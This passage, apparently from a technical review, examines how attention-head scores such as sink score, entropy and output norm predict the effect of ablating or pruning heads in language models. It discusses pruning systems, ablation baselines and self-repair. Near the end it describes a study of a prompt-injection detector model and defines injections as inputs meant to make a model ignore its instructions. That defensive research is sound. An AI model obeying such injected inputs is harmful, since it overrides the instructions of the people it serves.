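These can have opposite effects on the same head. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero, and the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors has a length of 1. The head's output then has a length of 0.05.

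- Removing the head reduces this to 0, a change of 0.05.
- Removing the sink token makes the other attention weights sum to 1, so the output grows to 1, a change of 0.95.

The second change is 19 times as large. In general, the ratio is $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the attention weight on the sink. As a head puts more attention on the sink, removing the head becomes safer and removing the sink becomes more disruptive. Preventing the head from attending to the sink has the same immediate effect on its output as removing the token.

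*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* shows that removing the first tokens can severely damage a model's predictions. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.40 on a book when it kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, but 5,158 when it kept only the 1,024 most recent. Replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks brought perplexity back down to 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered. The damage varied greatly between models. Perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, but from 14.99 to 460.29 in MPT-7B.

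Deleting the first token affects every head at once and can switch on many that were idle, which disturbs the model much more than removing a few of those heads. This result therefore does not show that the heads attending to the first token are necessary. Sok and colleagues make a similar point, that the token may be essential to the model as a whole even if some of the heads attending to it are not.

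If the BOS marker is left out of the input, the model can form a sink on the new first token. Peng and colleagues found that leaving it out raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss on short texts only from 2.66 to 2.79. In Mistral-7B, nearly all the first-token sinks disappeared, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Losing a sink is therefore not always harmful, although Barbero and colleagues saw a large increase in loss when they removed BOS from a model that had always been trained with it at the start.

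Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry in the sink token's key to zero. This is similar to forbidding attention to the token, since it greatly reduced the attention the token received across layers. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. They interpret this as evidence that the sink token's key carries useful information. But accuracy could also have dropped because idle heads became active, as happens when the sink token is missing.

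They also zeroed a few unusually large entries in the sink token's residual-stream vector. Accuracy on AVHBench fell from 71.6% to 0%. Since guessing would score above zero, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The drop shows that the model depends on the sink token, but it is not evidence about any single head.

### How far the two cases conflict

Sok and colleagues tested text models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Yoo and colleagues tested single heads in an omni model, on questions about video and sound. An omni model's input can include thousands of video and sound tokens, so even a small share of a head's attention may carry information the model needs. Neither study tested the same heads on both kinds of task, so the difference in results could come from the models, the tasks or both.

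A high sink score doesn't guarantee that a head is safe to remove. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain exceptions, and Qwen2.5-Omni seems to contain more. High-scoring heads may still be safer to remove on average, but six selected heads aren't enough to test this. A test would need to compare the average effects of ablating high-scoring and low-scoring heads in the same layers.

Someone who wants a smaller model for multiple-choice questions can accept pruning a few of the wrong heads if average accuracy barely falls, as it did at 12.5% pruning. But claiming that a particular head does nothing requires stronger evidence, including ablations on the kinds of text where that head stops attending to the sink.

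## Does a small output mean a head can be removed?

Output norm measures the size of what a head adds, so it is more direct evidence than a sink score that the head adds little. In *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do without the heads that have small outputs. They presented an expanded version, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In most models, they could zero more heads when they chose those with small outputs rather than high sink scores.

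### How the test worked

The expanded study compares six basic scores for finding inactive heads and a layer-relative version of each, twelve in total. The basic scores include entropy, the sink score (always measured at the first token), the average length of the value vectors, and two versions of output norm, one for the last token and one averaged over all tokens.

A threshold turns each score into a rule, such as "zero every head whose output norm is less than half the average for its layer". The researchers applied the rule afresh to every input, so the set of removed heads could change from one question to the next. They tried seven thresholds per score, removing up to about 30% of heads, and used random removal as a baseline. Testing 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families took 14 × 13 × 7 = 1,274 runs on MMLU. For each score, they looked for the largest average share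 of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

Removing many heads at once is in one respect a stricter test than removing them one at a time, because heads that could replace each other may be removed together.

Random removal, however, is an easy baseline to beat here. The researchers drew the random heads from the whole model rather than layer by layer, so they sometimes removed crucial heads like the one Bair and colleagues found in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

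### Which scores found the most removable heads

The layer-relative output norm, averaged over all tokens, identified the largest number of removable heads in 8 of the 14 models. Using the best score for each model, excluding the sink score, the researchers could zero an average of 12.18% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. With the sink score, they could zero only 4.61%.

The sink score did best in three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B. Entropy did not come first in any of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, which covered MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande. Low entropy counted as a sign of inactivity here, but heads that focus on a useful token also have low entropy, so this rule will remove them too.

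Sandoval-Segura and colleagues state that their scores beat the sink score in all cases on PIQA and WinoGrande, but their tables contain exceptions. The advantage is therefore a tendency across models and tasks, and it may not hold for a particular model.

The scores also differ in which heads they select for removal, although many heads with strong first-token sinks do have small outputs. In the first version of the study, the researchers set the thresholds so that output norm and the sink score each selected about 14% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. On average, about two-thirds of the heads selected by the sink score were also selected by output norm. Heads selected by both scores made up 43% of those selected by either, compared with 8% for a random set.

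### How much of the lead belongs to output norm?

The comparison between 12.18% and 4.61% is not quite fair, because the first figure uses whichever of eleven scores did best in each model, while the second uses the same score throughout. Taking the best of many scores raises the average even if none is better than the others. Suppose each of eleven scores identifies 8% of heads on average, with independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points in each model. The best of the eleven would then average about 11.2%. The real scores are correlated, so the inflation is probably smaller. The eleven also include entropy and the layer-relative version of the sink score, so the 12.18% does not measure output norm alone.

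A smaller comparison in the same study uses one version of output norm throughout. Across three models, the researchers could zero an average of 8.60% of heads when they chose them by the norm and 2.64% when they chose them by the sink score. Picking the best score for each model therefore doesn't fully explain the norm's lead, although three models are a small sample.

They also repeated this test with the norm of the written output, measured after the output projection, and could zero 8.29% of heads. An output matrix with large weights could turn a small head output into a large written one. The similar totals suggest that this doesn't happen often enough in these models to make the simpler score unreliable, though they don't show that the same heads were zeroed in both tests.

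The first version of the study also compared one norm score with the sink score in six models, using average accuracy on MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). The table shows the percentage of heads that the researchers could zero while keeping this average within 1% of the original. The second column gives the position of the sink in the example prompts they plotted.

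| Model | Position of the sink | Sink score | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First token | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First token | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First token | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Two tokens | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Second token | 2.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Two tokens | 7.4 | 25.6 |

Output norm did better in all six models, but its lead depended on the position of the sink. The lead averaged 1.5 points in the three models where the first token is the main sink and 13.2 points in the other three. With a stricter limit of 0.5%, the average leads were 3.6 and 12.4 points. Much of the norm's advantage seems to come from detecting idle heads wherever their sink is. The later results fit this explanation, since two of the three models where the sink score did better, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, have their main sink at the first token.

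A fairer comparison would locate each model's attention sinks before measuring the attention they receive. The researchers tried a second-token version of the sink score, intended for Qwen2.5-7B. They list it among several definitions that either performed poorly or didn't work across all models, but don't say which problem it had.

The sink score has another weakness, because a head in an early layer may attend to the first token and still write something that the model uses. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the first token's value vector with zeros in five consecutive layers at a time. Accuracy fell most when these were early layers, and the fall was large in the Llama models. Doing this in later layers did little harm in most models, though OLMo-2-7B was an exception.

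### How small is small?

In the first version of the study, the best threshold for output norm was 0.478 times the layer average, so a head could count as inactive even when its output was far from zero.

A rough calculation shows why removing such heads may still do little harm. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, four with outputs 0.4 times the average length and the other 28 with outputs of equal length. If all the outputs point in unrelated directions, removing the four changes the layer's combined output by about 14% of its length. If the four instead point in the same direction as each other, the change is about 27%. Their combined effect depends on direction as well as length, so a threshold on each head's norm can't guarantee that removing several heads is safe.

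The threshold is also relative to the layer, so a head that counts as inactive in a layer with large outputs may change the residual stream more than an active head in another layer.

The researchers also tried replacing the selected outputs with random noise instead of zeros. The noise had the same mean and standard deviation as the entries of the head's actual output. On MMLU, they could replace the outputs of more than 11% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B with noise and keep accuracy within 0.5% of the original, though zeroing worked for more heads.

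We would expect this if the size of the change matters. Replacing an output of length 1 with zeros changes it by 1, while replacing it with an unrelated vector of the same length changes it by about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The noise carried no information about the text, so the result is good evidence that the model didn't need the information in most of these outputs.

The study suggests that replacing a head's output with zeros works better because the output's entries average roughly zero. But the entries also average zero in a head that outputs (1, −1) on every input, and zeroing that head would remove a constant contribution. Replacing each head's output with its own average across inputs would show whether the model can do without even more heads when it keeps their constant contributions.

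### Does one threshold work everywhere?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the threshold of 0.478 worked well across datasets. Their overlap figures for Llama-3.1-8B also show that it selected a similar share of heads on each one: 14.6% on MMLU, 16.3% on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and 17.7% on WinoGrande. Each share equals the chance that a randomly chosen head is in the norm's set.

The evidence for the norm's stability across models is weaker. On ARC-Challenge, a sink-score threshold of 0.95 selected 4.2% of heads in OLMo-2-7B and 11.2% in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers contrast this with a norm threshold of 0.3, which selected 1.3% and 3.2%. The norm's gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratios between the models are similar, at 2.7 for the sink score and 2.5 for the norm. The norm looks steadier at these settings mainly because its threshold selected few heads in either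 model.

The expanded study found that fine-tuning changes attention behavior little or not at all, while models of different sizes in the same family can behave differently. A threshold chosen for a base model is therefore more likely to suit its fine-tuned version than a larger model from the same family.

### Different heads on different inputs

A rule that zeroes 14% of heads on each input can choose different heads each time, so it doesn't identify 14% that the model never needs. Using the norm threshold of 0.478, the researchers counted how often each head was inactive across MMLU's 14,042 test questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, no head was inactive on every question, and only 46 of its 1,024 heads were inactive on at least 95% of them. The difference was greater in Qwen2.5-7B, where only 6 of 784 heads (0.8%) were inactive that often, although the earlier table shows that the researchers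 could zero an average of 16.2% when they chose heads separately for each input.

The type of text explains some of this variation. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 educational web texts, each cut to 500 tokens. More heads tended to be inactive on prose and conversation than on code, mathematics, citations and lists. The proportion of a text's characters that were letters explained 29.5% of the variation in the share of inactive heads. Adding a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was English raised this to 35.8%.

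The study suggests that familiar English prose keeps more heads active, but in its own data such text had more inactive heads. A simpler possibility is that code and mathematics activate specialized heads that are inactive on ordinary prose, like the code-sensitive head in Llama 2-7B that Guo and colleagues described.

The set of inactive heads also changes during training. The researchers tested more than 100 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Fewer than 0.1% of its heads were inactive on MMLU before it had trained on 5 billion tokens. The share peaked at around 55 billion tokens and then generally declined, ending at 16.5% after 4 trillion. One head in layer 15 became inactive early but was active again by about 2 trillion tokens.

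Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that such a return to activity would be unlikely under the mutual-reinforcement account of sinks. But in that account, attention to the sink grows because the head's output is harmful at certain positions. If later training makes the output useful there, the gradient can change sign and reduce attention to the sink. The finding therefore challenges the idea that the loop is permanent, but doesn't necessarily show that the loop doesn't exist.

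### What about heads with large outputs?

The experiments test whether small-output heads are safe to remove as a group. They don't test whether large-output heads matter, because the researchers never removed the heads with the largest outputs to see whether this did more damage than removing heads at random. A head can have a large output that later layers don't use or that another head cancels.

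The results also do not show that output norm ranks heads by importance. Suppose a score ranks the least important 14% of heads below the rest but orders the heads within each group at random. It would pass a test that removes the bottom 14%, but it could not be used to tell which of the remaining 86% matter most. Its rank correlation with the ablation effect would still be about 0.36, entirely because it separates the two groups.

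Accuracy on multiple-choice questions could also miss some of the damage. The model only chooses among a few given answers, so the effect of removing heads can't build up over a long written response. In the first version of the study, the researchers also tested three models on GSM8K, where a model must write out its solution. They could zero 26.8% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 16.0% in OLMo-2-7B and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B while staying within 1% of the original accuracy. These results are encouraging but cover only one kind of writing. In the expanded study, the researchers describe generation as a natural next step and warn that a model with too many heads removed could, for example, produce a token from another language.

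### Output size in pruning systems

The method from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues doesn't by itself make a model faster, because a head's output must be computed before its norm can be measured. To save computation, a pruning system has to predict which heads will have small outputs and skip them. Such systems scored heads by output size years before this study.

Wang, Zhang and Han (2020), in *SpAtten*, designed computer hardware that removes heads and tokens while a model runs. Their score for a head is the sum of the absolute values of its output entries over all tokens, added up across the layers processed so far:

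$$S_h = \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \sum_d \left| z^{(\ell,h)}_{i,d} \right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $i$ the token position and $d$ the entry in the head output. After each layer, the system finds the heads with the lowest totals and drops them from all later layers. Wang and colleagues reason that heads with larger outputs should influence the result more, because the next step multiplies the joined head outputs by a matrix. Their reasoning doesn't account for the possibility that the matrix enlarges some outputs and shrinks others.

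The sum of absolute values also differs from the norm. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a norm of 1, but their sums are 1 and 2. SpAtten's score is therefore higher for heads whose outputs are spread over many entries, even when the norm is the same.

Adding the scores across layers is a more serious problem because it treats heads with the same number in different layers as related, although the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in one layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's behavior, but it would change SpAtten's totals and might change which heads it removes. Whether SpAtten removes a head therefore depends partly on the outputs of unrelated heads in earlier layers.

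Wang and colleagues tested the system on 30 benchmarks using BERT and GPT-2 models and found little or no loss of accuracy. But they left the first 30% of layers out of head pruning, tried several pruning levels for each task, and fine-tuned the models for about two hours on average to recover accuracy. Removing heads reduced computation and memory traffic by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 3.8 for removing tokens in GPT-2. The results show that the whole system worked with mild head pruning, but they provide little evidence of how well the score picked the heads.

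In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA used output norm to permanently prune the 15-billion-parameter language model Nemotron-4 into smaller models called Minitron. They chose scores that need only forward passes because computing gradients for such a large model takes too much memory. They ran 1,024 sample texts through the model and measured the norm of each head's output before the output projection. They used similar scores for feed-forward neurons and the entries of the residual stream.

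The pruned model's loss depended on how the scores were combined. The adopted method averaged each score over the tokens of a text, then took the square root of the sum of squares across texts. This gave a loss of 7.18 immediately after the model was pruned to about 8 billion parameters. Averaging over both tokens and texts gave 7.21, while using the variance for both gave 10.55. These figures combine the effects of removing heads, neurons and residual-stream entries, so they don't show which method is best for heads alone.

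None of these models was usable before further training. Guessing evenly among Nemotron's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45, so a loss of 7.18 means the pruned model had lost most of its ability. After the researchers trained a similarly pruned model to imitate the original on 1.8 billion tokens, its loss was 2.05. They also used the removed heads to modify some of the remaining ones, which improved accuracy. The finished model's performance therefore reflects the retraining and these modifications as well as the choice of heads.

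The 8-billion-parameter Minitron also kept all 48 heads in each layer. Muralidharan and colleagues compared versions with 32 and 48 heads, which also differed in other dimensions, and chose one that saved parameters elsewhere. This model scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 25.2% to 54.7% for slightly larger models made with four other pruning methods, but the head score can't explain its success because it kept every head. The 4-billion-parameter model kept 24 heads per layer, which is some evidence that a model can recover after losing half its heads, but doesn't show that removing the half with the smallest outputs was better than removing another half.

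Later work uses the same approach. NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), again scores heads by their activations, using only forward passes. NIRVANA (2025) sums squared output norms. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the Minitron approach to a Polish language model, describes components with consistently small activations as candidates for removal, but it gives formulas only for the residual stream and the feed-forward networks, not for heads.

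The main NVIDIA study compares ways of averaging output norms, but it does not compare output norm with entropy, gradients or random choice as a way to score heads. A direct test would use each score to prune the same number of heads from each layer, leaving everything else unchanged. It would measure the loss before retraining, to show how much damage each choice did, and again after equal amounts of retraining, to show whether the difference lasts.

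Heads with small outputs can apparently remain in a model after pruning. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the two models have strikingly similar patterns of inactive heads. In the smaller model, 23 of 672 heads (3.4%) were inactive on at least 95% of MMLU questions, compared with 4.5% in the larger one. The inactive heads in the smaller model may instead have arisen during training after the pruning.

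## Why can a head with a large output have little effect?

Zeroing heads with small outputs usually does little harm, but zeroing heads with large outputs may also do little. The length of a head's output only sets an upper limit on how much removing it can change the model's predictions. The actual change also depends on the output's direction, what replaces it and how later layers process the change.

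### From norm to effect

Let $o_i$ be the vector that a head writes at position $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at the point where the head writes. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length gives the rate. If the outputs are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, zeroing the head changes the loss by

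$$\Delta_h \approx -\sum_i g_i \cdot o_i = -\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert o_i \rVert \cos \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the effect at one position is at most $\lVert g_i \rVert \lVert o_i \rVert$ in size. Output norm measures $\lVert o_i \rVert$ and leaves out the size of the gradient and the angle.

Suppose the gradient is (2, 0), and consider three possible head outputs, each with a norm of 1. Removing (1, 0) lowers the loss by 2, removing (−1, 0) raises it by 2, and removing (0, 1) leaves it unchanged.

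The angle between a head's output and the gradient matters a great deal, because most directions in a wide residual stream are nearly perpendicular to any given one. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 entries, so a vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient. Its effect is about 1/28 of the largest effect a vector of that length could have. Trained heads don't write in random directions, but one head could still have ten times the norm of another yet have a smaller effect.

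### When the linear estimate fails

A lemma in *Entropy Meets Importance* adds a second term, which depends on the squared output norm. For a single head it becomes

$$\Delta_h \le I_h + \frac{\beta}{2} \, \overline{\lVert z_h \rVert^2}$$

Here $I_h$ is the output-times-gradient score from the first section, the bar marks an average over tokens and texts, and $\beta$ is a limit on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes with the head output. Doubling the output doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

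*Entropy Meets Importance* argues that the second term is usually negligible, because normalization keeps outputs from growing too large and the gradient is never close to perpendicular to a head's output. But one way a head with a large output can have little effect is for that output to be perpendicular to the gradient. The first term is then close to zero, and the second may account for most of the effect.

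The second term also matters when the model is confident and correct, because the gradient is then tiny. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 5, all of it from one head, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-5})$, or 0.007. The linear estimate of the increase in loss from removing the head is 0.033, but the score drops to 0 and the loss actually rises by 0.686, about 20 times as much. Adding a second-order term based on the curvature at the starting point raises the estimate only to 0.117, because the curvature increases as the score falls.

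A valid limit must therefore use the largest curvature anywhere between the intact and the ablated output. For two-class problems, the study uses 1/4 times the squared size of the output matrix, which is valid over that whole range. This figure assumes that the output matrix produces the answer scores directly, but most heads have further layers above them.

The lemma gives only an upper limit on a head's effect, so a head with a large output can still have little effect. If the gradient and curvature are moderate, a small output ensures a small effect, which helps explain why models can do without so many of their small-output heads.

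### Constant outputs and the choice of baseline

Under mean ablation, the head's average output $\bar{o}$ stays in place, so the linear estimate becomes $-\sum_i g_i \cdot (o_i - \bar{o})$. Only the deviation from the average counts. The squared norm splits into the same two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{o} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert o - \bar{o} \rVert^2$$

If the constant part of a head's output $o$ has length 10 and the varying part has length 1, the output has a norm of about 10, but mean ablation changes the residual stream by a vector of length 1. The norm of $o - \bar{o}$ is therefore a better score to test with mean ablation than the norm of $o$.

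An experiment on GPT-2 small shows how much the baseline can matter. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated 100 tokens of web text so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. They tracked a neuron in the last layer that makes the model less confident. Its activation averaged about 9 during the second copy. Replacing the output of the strongest induction head with its average lowered the activation only to about 8. Forcing the same head to attend only to the first token, its usual resting state, lowered it to about 4.

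The head therefore accounts for about 1 unit of activation when measured against one baseline and 5 against the other. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the head's average output carries a general signal that the text is repeating. They averaged over the second copy only, so the replacement kept this signal. An average over ordinary text would probably have removed most of it. The experiment measured one neuron rather than the loss, but it shows that a nearly constant output can matter, and that whether an output counts as constant depends on which texts are averaged.

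Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, made a related comparison in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They replaced every head's attention pattern with its average over many texts. In a separate test, they set every pattern to zero, which removes the heads. When the task was to find names in text, the intact model scored 0.92, the model with average patterns 0.89 and the model without heads 0.57. On CoLA, the grammar test, the scores were 0.47, 0.31 and 0.09.

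Much of what the heads contributed on these tasks therefore did not depend on choosing where to attend in each text. Their outputs still varied from text to text because the value vectors came from the actual tokens. Hassid and colleagues also trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which may have made up for some of the damage.

A mistake in the ablation code can also make norm and effect disagree. Huang warns against zeroing a slice of the attention layer's final output, because the output projection has already mixed all the heads by that point. On a copying task, effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

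### Outputs that later layers barely read

Some components write large vectors in directions that have almost no direct influence on the prediction. The clearest examples are neurons rather than heads. At the end of GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 entries of the residual stream into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the stream barely affect these scores directly, and that a few last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights write almost entirely in those directions.

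These neurons still affect the output through the final normalization, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. A neuron that makes the stream longer shrinks all the token scores by the same factor. If two tokens have scores of 6 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores lowers this to 0.73, which changes the loss but not the accuracy, because the first token is still the top choice.

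The final normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. A last-layer head could in principle work the same way. Its effect would then look negligible when measured by accuracy but substantial when measured by loss.

### Heads that oppose each other

Two heads with large outputs can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to an answer's score and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Removing only one changes the score by 3 if the other's output stays fixed. Cancellation between fixed outputs can therefore explain why removing a group of heads has little effect, but not why removing a single head has little effect.

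*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports this pattern in five models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images. The researchers identified heads that drive false answers when the inputs conflict, and heads that resist them. On 500 test cases, false answers became less common when the researchers zeroed the driving heads and more common when they zeroed the resisting heads. Zeroing both groups gave a rate between those two, and zeroing the same number of random heads left the rate close to the original.

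A single head's effects can also cancel across inputs. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.5 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its average ablation effect is zero. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 0.5, which shows that the head affects the loss.

### Erasure and self-repair

Later components can also react to a head's output, so removing the head changes their output too. When this change makes up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages backups. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the token the model currently ranks highest.

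Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through other components. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the drop in score when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Using resample ablation on a million tokens, they found self-repair in many later-layer heads of Pythia-1B and similar results in other models.

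Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relationship to the change in the score after ablation.

Part of the repair comes from normalization, and this part can increase with the size of the output. Suppose removing a last-layer head changes the number that the final normalization divides by from $S$ to $S'$. The correct token's score then changes by

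$$\Delta \text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21. Removal makes the stream 2% shorter, which boosts the remaining score enough to offset more than half of the loss. Removing a large output that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream most, so it also produces the largest boost.

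Rushing and Nanda checked the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its greatest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 for all of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They estimate that normalization may account for around 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of neurons, different on each prompt, that normally erase part of a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is ablated.

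Removing a head with a large output can have little effect if other heads compensate, which is called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on the task of predicting who received an object. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads lower that name's score. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, changes in the two later heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

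*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components that appear to compensate for a removed head were already opposing its signal in the intact model, in proportion to the signal's strength, rather than switching on in response to damage. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and later components subtract 0.6 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.4, although the head's output reflects the full 1.0.

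To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 changed their contribution roughly linearly with the signal, as expected if the argument is right, and 52 of these opposed the signal. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

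Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components for their links to words about truth, so the figure of 52 doesn't show how common opposition is in general. But in GPT-2 small's name-prediction task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two studies used different tasks and components, so neither figure is likely to hold for all heads.

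Whether self-repair makes output norm a worse score depends on what the score is used for. Compensation is helpful in pruning, and a norm that ignores it overstates how much removing the head would harm the model. If the goal is to explain how the intact model reaches its answer, the ablation effect may be the misleading measure, because self-repair can hide the head's contribution.

### The same norm at different depths

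Each component normalizes the stream before reading it, so an output's effect depends on how large it is relative to the stream at that point. The stream tends to get longer as layers add to it. If the additions were perpendicular vectors of length 1, the stream would have a length of 2 after four additions and 10 after a hundred. One more such vector would turn the stream by about 27 degrees after four additions, but only about 6 degrees after a hundred. Real layers sometimes erase earlier contributions, so the growth needn't be this regular. BERT largely avoids this growth by normalizing the stream after every addition.

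When two heads write outputs with equal norms, the one in the later layer tends to have less influence. Both outputs take up the same share of the stream at the last layer, but the layers in between have already read the earlier one, when the stream's norm was smaller and the output was a larger part of it. The layer-relative score doesn't correct for this, since it sets the average in every layer to 1. Dividing the written output's norm by the stream's norm at that layer would do so more directly.

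Norm can also fail to predict the effects of heads within one layer, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested whether four measures predicted the ablation effects of the 32 heads in one layer of Gemma 4 31B. The measures included the size of each head's activations, how much that size varied and the size of the head's output matrix. Together the four explained 15% of the variation in effect, and none was statistically significant. Four random measures would be expected to explain about 13%. A sample this small could still miss a moderate relationship.

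The most notable head in that layer had 2.8 times the effect of comparison heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times the effect of comparison heads with output matrices of similar size. For this head at least, the norm before the output projection left out something relevant to its effect.

### Heads that matter on a few tokens

Averaging over tokens can also rank heads in the wrong order. A head that writes a long vector on a few tokens can have a lower average norm than one that writes a short vector on every token. If the first head supplies the right answer on those few tokens and later layers don't use the second head's output, removing the second head would do less harm, despite its higher average norm. Ranking heads by the 99th percentile of their norms would put the first head higher, as long as it writes long vectors on more than 1% of tokens.

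Heads with such narrow roles exist. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". On all 64 prompts they collected in which the next token was the next label in a numbered or lettered list, removing this head's direct contribution lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head's. They did not measure output norms, so it isn't known whether this head's output is also unusually large on those tokens.

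### Does adding direction give a better score?

The norm of a head's output leaves out its direction, so one remedy is to measure how far the output points toward the model's decision. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried this in the influence-score experiment described in the first section. Their model detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. They chose the heads to remove by "contribution", by "direction" or by a product of the two.

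The definitions make this a less direct test of norm against direction than the labels suggest. "Contribution" is not an output norm. It measures how close a head's output $z$ is to a combined vector $r$, using sums of absolute values:

$$\text{proximity}(z, r) = \max\big(\lVert r \rVert_1 - \lVert z - r \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

If $r$ is (10, 0), outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal norms but proximities of 1 and 0, so proximity already depends on direction. The "direction" score is the dot product of the output with the difference between the two classes' output weights, so doubling the output doubles the score. In effect, the score replaces the gradient in the linear estimate with one fixed vector for all layers. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this is less accurate for early layers, whose outputs are processed further.

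F1 fell by at most 0.015 from about 0.91, and no criterion caused the largest drop in both groups of decisions.

The researchers also chose heads for their role in recognizing harmless prompts, but removing these heads mainly damaged the detection of injections. Correct detections fell by 130 when the heads were chosen by contribution score, by 273 with direction and by 138 with the combination. Correct decisions on harmless prompts fell by 8 with contribution and by 9 with the combination, and rose by 47 with direction, out of more than 20,000. The chosen heads apparently affect the model but aren't the ones responsible for its decisions on harmless prompts.

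The study also does not compare these heads with six random heads, so the drops may be no larger than chance would produce. A clearer test would select three sets of heads, one by norm alone, one by cosine with the gradient alone and one by the product of output and gradient, and compare each set with random heads from the same layers.

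## How should the scores be used and checked on a new model?

Entropy, confidence and output norm can narrow down which heads of a new model to study, but only ablation can show whether they predict importance in that model. Researchers should therefore compute the scores on the intact model, then test the scores by removing a sample of heads. The input texts should resemble those the model will handle in use, since a head that is inactive on prose may be active on code.

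### Find the sink tokens

Low entropy and high confidence are hard to interpret without knowing which tokens are sinks. The search for sinks should cover every position, averaging the attention each token receives over the queries that can attend to it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that entropy is near zero when attention collapses onto one token, wherever that token is. Heads with low entropy but little attention on the first token are therefore good places to look for other sinks, though some of these heads will be focused on useful words.

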